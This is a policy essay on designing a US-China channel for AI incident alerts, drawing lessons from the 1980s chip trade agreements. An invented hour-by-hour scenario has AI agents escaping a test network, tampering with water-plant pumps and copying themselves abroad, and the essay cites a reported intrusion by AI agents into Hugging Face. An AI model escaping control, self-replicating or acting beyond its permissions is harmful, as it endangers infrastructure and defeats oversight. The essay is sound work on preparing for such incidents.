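The 1986 side letter named a foreign share of 20 percent without defining which chips were foreign, and each government later used the count that suited it. The word "incident" could cause the same argument, because Chinese law already applies the idea differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires AI companies to report "illegal content" to the government. In China, that includes political speech that American law protects.

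After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested a narrower definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their definition covers a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property so seriously that the response must be urgent and large. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that one side blames on the other's government.

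A narrow definition keeps alerts rare enough for people to take them seriously. But this one requires danger to life or property, and a company whose model weights have just been stolen may not know whether anyone is in danger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found this problem in existing laws. Under California's law on advanced AI, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. Most of the EU's definition also requires harm, and a warning after harm has occurred may come too late. They prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires members to report any case of smallpox. Their equivalents for AI are a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

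Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. This is a weak test of the whole scheme, because Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases themselves. The argument for warning before harm occurs is stronger, because anyone can confirm the gap by reading the laws. The channel could therefore treat the three triggers as always reportable and use Elmgren and Koh's definition for everything else.

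Someone also has to decide whether an event qualifies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of each side sending warnings about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But if criminals used a downloaded Chinese model against an American hospital, the Americans would know first. It would be safer to let either government send an alert about any model whenever it thinks an event meets the definition. The United States caused resentment in 1987 when it decided alone that Japan had broken its promises and imposed tariffs, but an unnecessary alert does the other side much less harm than a tariff.

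### Where company data stays

Chipmakers sent some confidential figures directly to the US Commerce Department and others to MITI, but from 1991 they kept the figures themselves unless someone filed a complaint. The 1991 method suits AI best, because no American or Chinese laboratory would willingly send the logs of an unreleased model to the other country's government. The laboratory could preserve its logs and show them to its own government, which would send the other side a short factual notice.

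The drawback is that the other government would have to take the notice on trust. Americans could not see MITI's data either, and they ended up collecting their own evidence and imposing tariffs. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a paper on the year's incidents involving AI agents, recommends a preserved record of evidence and agreed terms for independent access to it. Its precedent is a joint procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers developed for earthquakes. The procedure shows that wary neighbours can agree on one, but responding to an earthquake doesn't expose company secrets, as investigating an AI incident might.

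It would help a little if the company computed a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code, on the first day and sent it to both governments. The governments couldn't learn anything about the logs' contents from the code, but if they later agreed to a joint review, they could use it to check whether anyone had altered the logs since, though not whether the logs were complete.

The chip record is only partly encouraging for an AI incident agreement. South Korean chipmakers disclosed their accounts in 1992 and 1993 because showing their real costs lowered most of the duties they faced. An AI laboratory that has had an embarrassing accident has no such reason to disclose its records.

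Each government also needs one office that receives alerts at any hour. The Asia Society lists nine American bodies with some role in advanced AI, and a similar number in China. For the United States, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI. They prefer civilian offices because China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

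### How fast to reply

The 1986 agreement allowed 14 days for consultations over a suspiciously cheap chip, which would be far too long if an AI system were attacking a power network. Governments already set shorter deadlines for their own companies.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| China, more serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 to 4 hours |
| EU code of practice, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
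| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The Chinese deadlines took effect in November 2025, according to PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the European deadlines and compares them with China's plans. A company following the European code could meet its deadline and still tell its government a day later than a Chinese company would.

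Existing phone lines between Washington and Beijing are no faster. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, and that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001.

Officials who reply quickly will sometimes be wrong, and a false statement made in a crisis is hard to take back. The governments could reduce this risk by asking for very little at first. The receiving office might have one hour to confirm that a qualified person has read the alert. The sender would have to give the basic facts within six hours of the alert and a fuller account within 72. The unanswered calls are good evidence that the governments need a duty to acknowledge an alert. Nothing in the chip record or the AI proposals shows that six hours is better than four or twelve, so officials would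 have to test the deadlines in exercises.

### Penalties and the link to trade

Penalties in an AI incident agreement would fall mostly on the incidents that a government had honestly reported, because a hidden AI accident is much harder to detect than a low chip price. The best argument for penalties is that they worked in 1987, when Japanese companies followed MITI's guidance more closely after the United States imposed tariffs.

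Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. The EU code addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator can compel companies in those nine industries to cooperate, but no regulator can compel the United States and China, so the case against punishing reports is even stronger between the two governments, though it rests on analogy. Penalizing proven concealment would make sense in principle, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as proof.

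Most of the American proposals would also keep safety separate from trade. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only to get looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make Chinese models safer. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree and add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

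Linking the channel to trade talks still has some advantages. The talks produced the channel, and they bring senior officials together regularly. But officials may put off the hard subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The greater danger is that the channel could end with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Neither side would give up anything by signing a one-sentence commitment to keep the channel open whatever happens to the truce, and a government that refused would reveal that it saw the channel as a bargaining chip.

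### Who takes part

The chip negotiators consulted American producers but left out the buyers, who later got rid of the price floors. They also left out Europe, which filed a GATT complaint against Japan. An incident channel is less likely to provoke such opposition, because exchanging warnings doesn't raise anyone's prices. Elmgren and Koh favour a purely bilateral channel, which is quicker to run and has fewer competing agendas. China seems to prefer that too. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that Beijing uses bilateral channels for private, substantive exchanges and multilateral meetings for publicity.

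However, the people who can stop an incident may not work for either government. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose putting industry and cybersecurity representatives in working groups under the main dialogue.

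Users matter mainly because they witness incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation systems record 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others add to it, and air traffic staff supplied extra information for about 7 percent of the reports. A water company or hospital might similarly notice a misbehaving AI system before its developer does.

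Many other countries have no comparable system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on reporting serious AI incidents, of which only 27 record a rule or recommendation to report and 78 record that none exists. The United Kingdom and Australia have two such provisions each, and the United Arab Emirates has none. Washington and Beijing could run the channel by themselves but promise to copy alerts to any country where the incident is happening. That promise would also address Europe's 1986 complaint that the United States and Japan had settled matters affecting others without consulting them.

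### When the terms expire

The chip agreements of 1986 and 1991 each lasted about five years. The first expiry gave computer makers a date to organise around, and Japan used the second to end government targets. The price floors might have lasted longer without a deadline. But a deadline also lets either side demand something for renewal, and an incident channel could lapse during a quarrel, when the two countries most needed it.

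The governments could avoid this by keeping the channel open until one side gives six months' notice, while officials review its definitions and deadlines twice a year and after every serious alert. Five years would be far too long to keep the same definitions, since an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period.

Regular use matters as much as the legal term. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges to keep the channel working between emergencies. Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, as their model. It is a mixed precedent, since the two countries have kept it for decades but China cancelled its meetings, among others, after Pelosi's visit.

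### An invented incident, hour by hour

Everything in this example is invented. An American company called Fenwick is testing AI agents that maintain industrial software. At 1 a.m. on a winter Saturday in Washington, 2 p.m. in Beijing, its engineers discover that 30 agents have left the test network. The agents are running on rented servers in Singapore and changing pump settings at eight water plants, six in China and two in Malaysia. The US and Chinese governments have adopted the terms suggested above.

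| Hour | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fenwick finds the missing agents and tries to shut them down | It hopes to fix the problem quietly and tells nobody |
| 2 | Fenwick calls CAISI, saves its logs and computes their fingerprint | Its lawyers want to review the call first |
| 3 | Washington alerts Beijing to a loss of control, gives the server addresses and includes the fingerprint | American agencies argue over who may send the alert |
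| 4 | Beijing confirms that an expert has read the alert | The duty officer has no authority to reply |
| 6 | A Chinese water plant traces false readings to Singapore servers paid for by an American company | Officials who have not seen the alert assume sabotage |
| 9 | Washington describes the pump software involved and how to block the agents, and copies Singapore and Malaysia | Security officials remove the useful details |
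| 12 | The server company in Singapore cuts off 27 agents, but three have copied themselves to another country | That country has no contact point |
| 75 | Washington sends its fuller account | Beijing asks for the logs and Washington refuses |

The channel would matter most at hour 6. Xiao warns that governments with little trust and little time may mistake a technical failure for an attack. In the example, Chinese officials could match the server addresses to an alert they had received three hours earlier. If, at hour 3, Washington had instead requested a call on the Defense Telephone Link, the call could not have started before hour 51.

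Beijing might still suspect that the alert was a cover story for a deliberate attack, and the first message could not prove otherwise. Instructions that stopped the agents would be more convincing than any assurance. The fingerprint would help only later, if the two sides agreed to examine the logs together.

The most likely failure is that Fenwick is slow to call its government. The treaty terms have no effect until it does, so much of the channel's speed depends on domestic rules. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped, but they think waiting until those systems are ready would be riskier.

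A harder case would be an unknown person running a downloaded Chinese model on the same servers. No one in Fenwick's position would be there to notice the problem or save the logs. The first alert would have to come from a country with a damaged water plant, and the model's developer could offer little more than advice on blocking it.

### How the current proposals compare

Most of the current proposals concern the wider AI dialogue, so they settle only some of the terms an incident channel needs.

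| Choice | Sheehan | MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Emerging threats | Urgent developments, within a short list of technical risks | Major incidents, unexpected model behaviour and software weaknesses | Events needing an urgent, large-scale response |
| Company data | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Technical facts only |
| Speed | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Faster than existing hotlines |
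| Penalties and trade | No bargaining over chips | Export controls kept separate | No new sanctions just before talks | Voluntary, with no enforceable duties |
| Who takes part | Officials, plus unofficial experts | Senior officials with technical experts | Emergency contacts in agencies, with links to outside experts | Civilian agencies of the two countries |
| Expiry or review | Adapt if the approach proves too weak | Regular meetings | Contacts that become more formal over time | Provisions for renewal |

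Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange threat information and methods of testing models. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. This approach fits the chip record on standards and export controls, where cooperation worked best when each side wanted the result anyway. It fits an incident channel less well because, while a country benefits from testing its own models, a warning mostly benefits the country that receives it, so each side has to expect warnings in return.

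MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, pay more attention to who attends the talks. They blame the weak results of the 2024 Geneva talks on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society describes the American side as generalists, so the two accounts differ on the delegation, but in both the right people did not meet. MacCarthy and Schonander also thought in July 2026 that the next talks could not achieve a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. The governments announced the incident channel two months later but have not agreed on any red lines, so the prediction was partly right.

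Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue and to begin with emergency contact points. The contact points are the most practical idea in these proposals, and officials could name them in a week. The advice about timing is reasonable but not essential, since the New York talks went ahead even though American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation five days after Xiao's article appeared.

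RAND favors incident reporting as a subject, which suits the channel. It does not work out the terms, but it suggests that Americans could learn from China's experience of running such systems. In 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues found overlap in how the two countries approach AI governance as well as in how they describe AI risks, and this overlap could give officials a first list of shared terms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create openings for harm. It judges verification methods and shared protocols to be among the more suitable areas, and an incident template is a simple shared protocol.

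### Would sharing help a rival catch up?

RAND raises the objection that helping a rival make its AI safer may lead the rival to take more risks, just as better seatbelts and brakes may lead a driver to go faster. For example, more reliable Chinese models would be more useful to China's armed forces but could still fail in a crisis.

Sheehan replies that the balance between safety and capability gains matters. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it. The principle is sound, but nobody can measure safety and capability that neatly in advance, and American and Chinese officials would probably estimate them differently.

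The objection is much weaker against an incident alert than against shared research. In the invented case, Washington sent server addresses and a way to block the agents, but not the method Fenwick used to train them. Beijing would learn something useful, that an American model could escape a test network and operate pumps, but it would probably have learned this anyway from what happened at its own water plants.

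### Would unverified promises create false confidence?

If no reports came through the channel for a year, officials could not tell whether nothing had happened or the other side had hidden something. The chip negotiators, by contrast, had sales figures to argue about. Officials might also relax their own precautions because an agreement existed.

Sheehan argues that dialogue should build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its honesty. He thinks experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. They often can, but an official who understands the risks may still know very little about what a company in the same country is doing.

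Officials could also compare the alerts they received with incidents that later became public through journalists, researchers or victims. Suppose ten Chinese incidents that met the definition came to light over two years, and Beijing had reported seven of them through the channel. Washington would know that China used the channel, but not reliably. Beijing could run the same comparison on American companies. The comparison would probably make both governments look more reliable than they are, because well-hidden incidents would appear in neither list.
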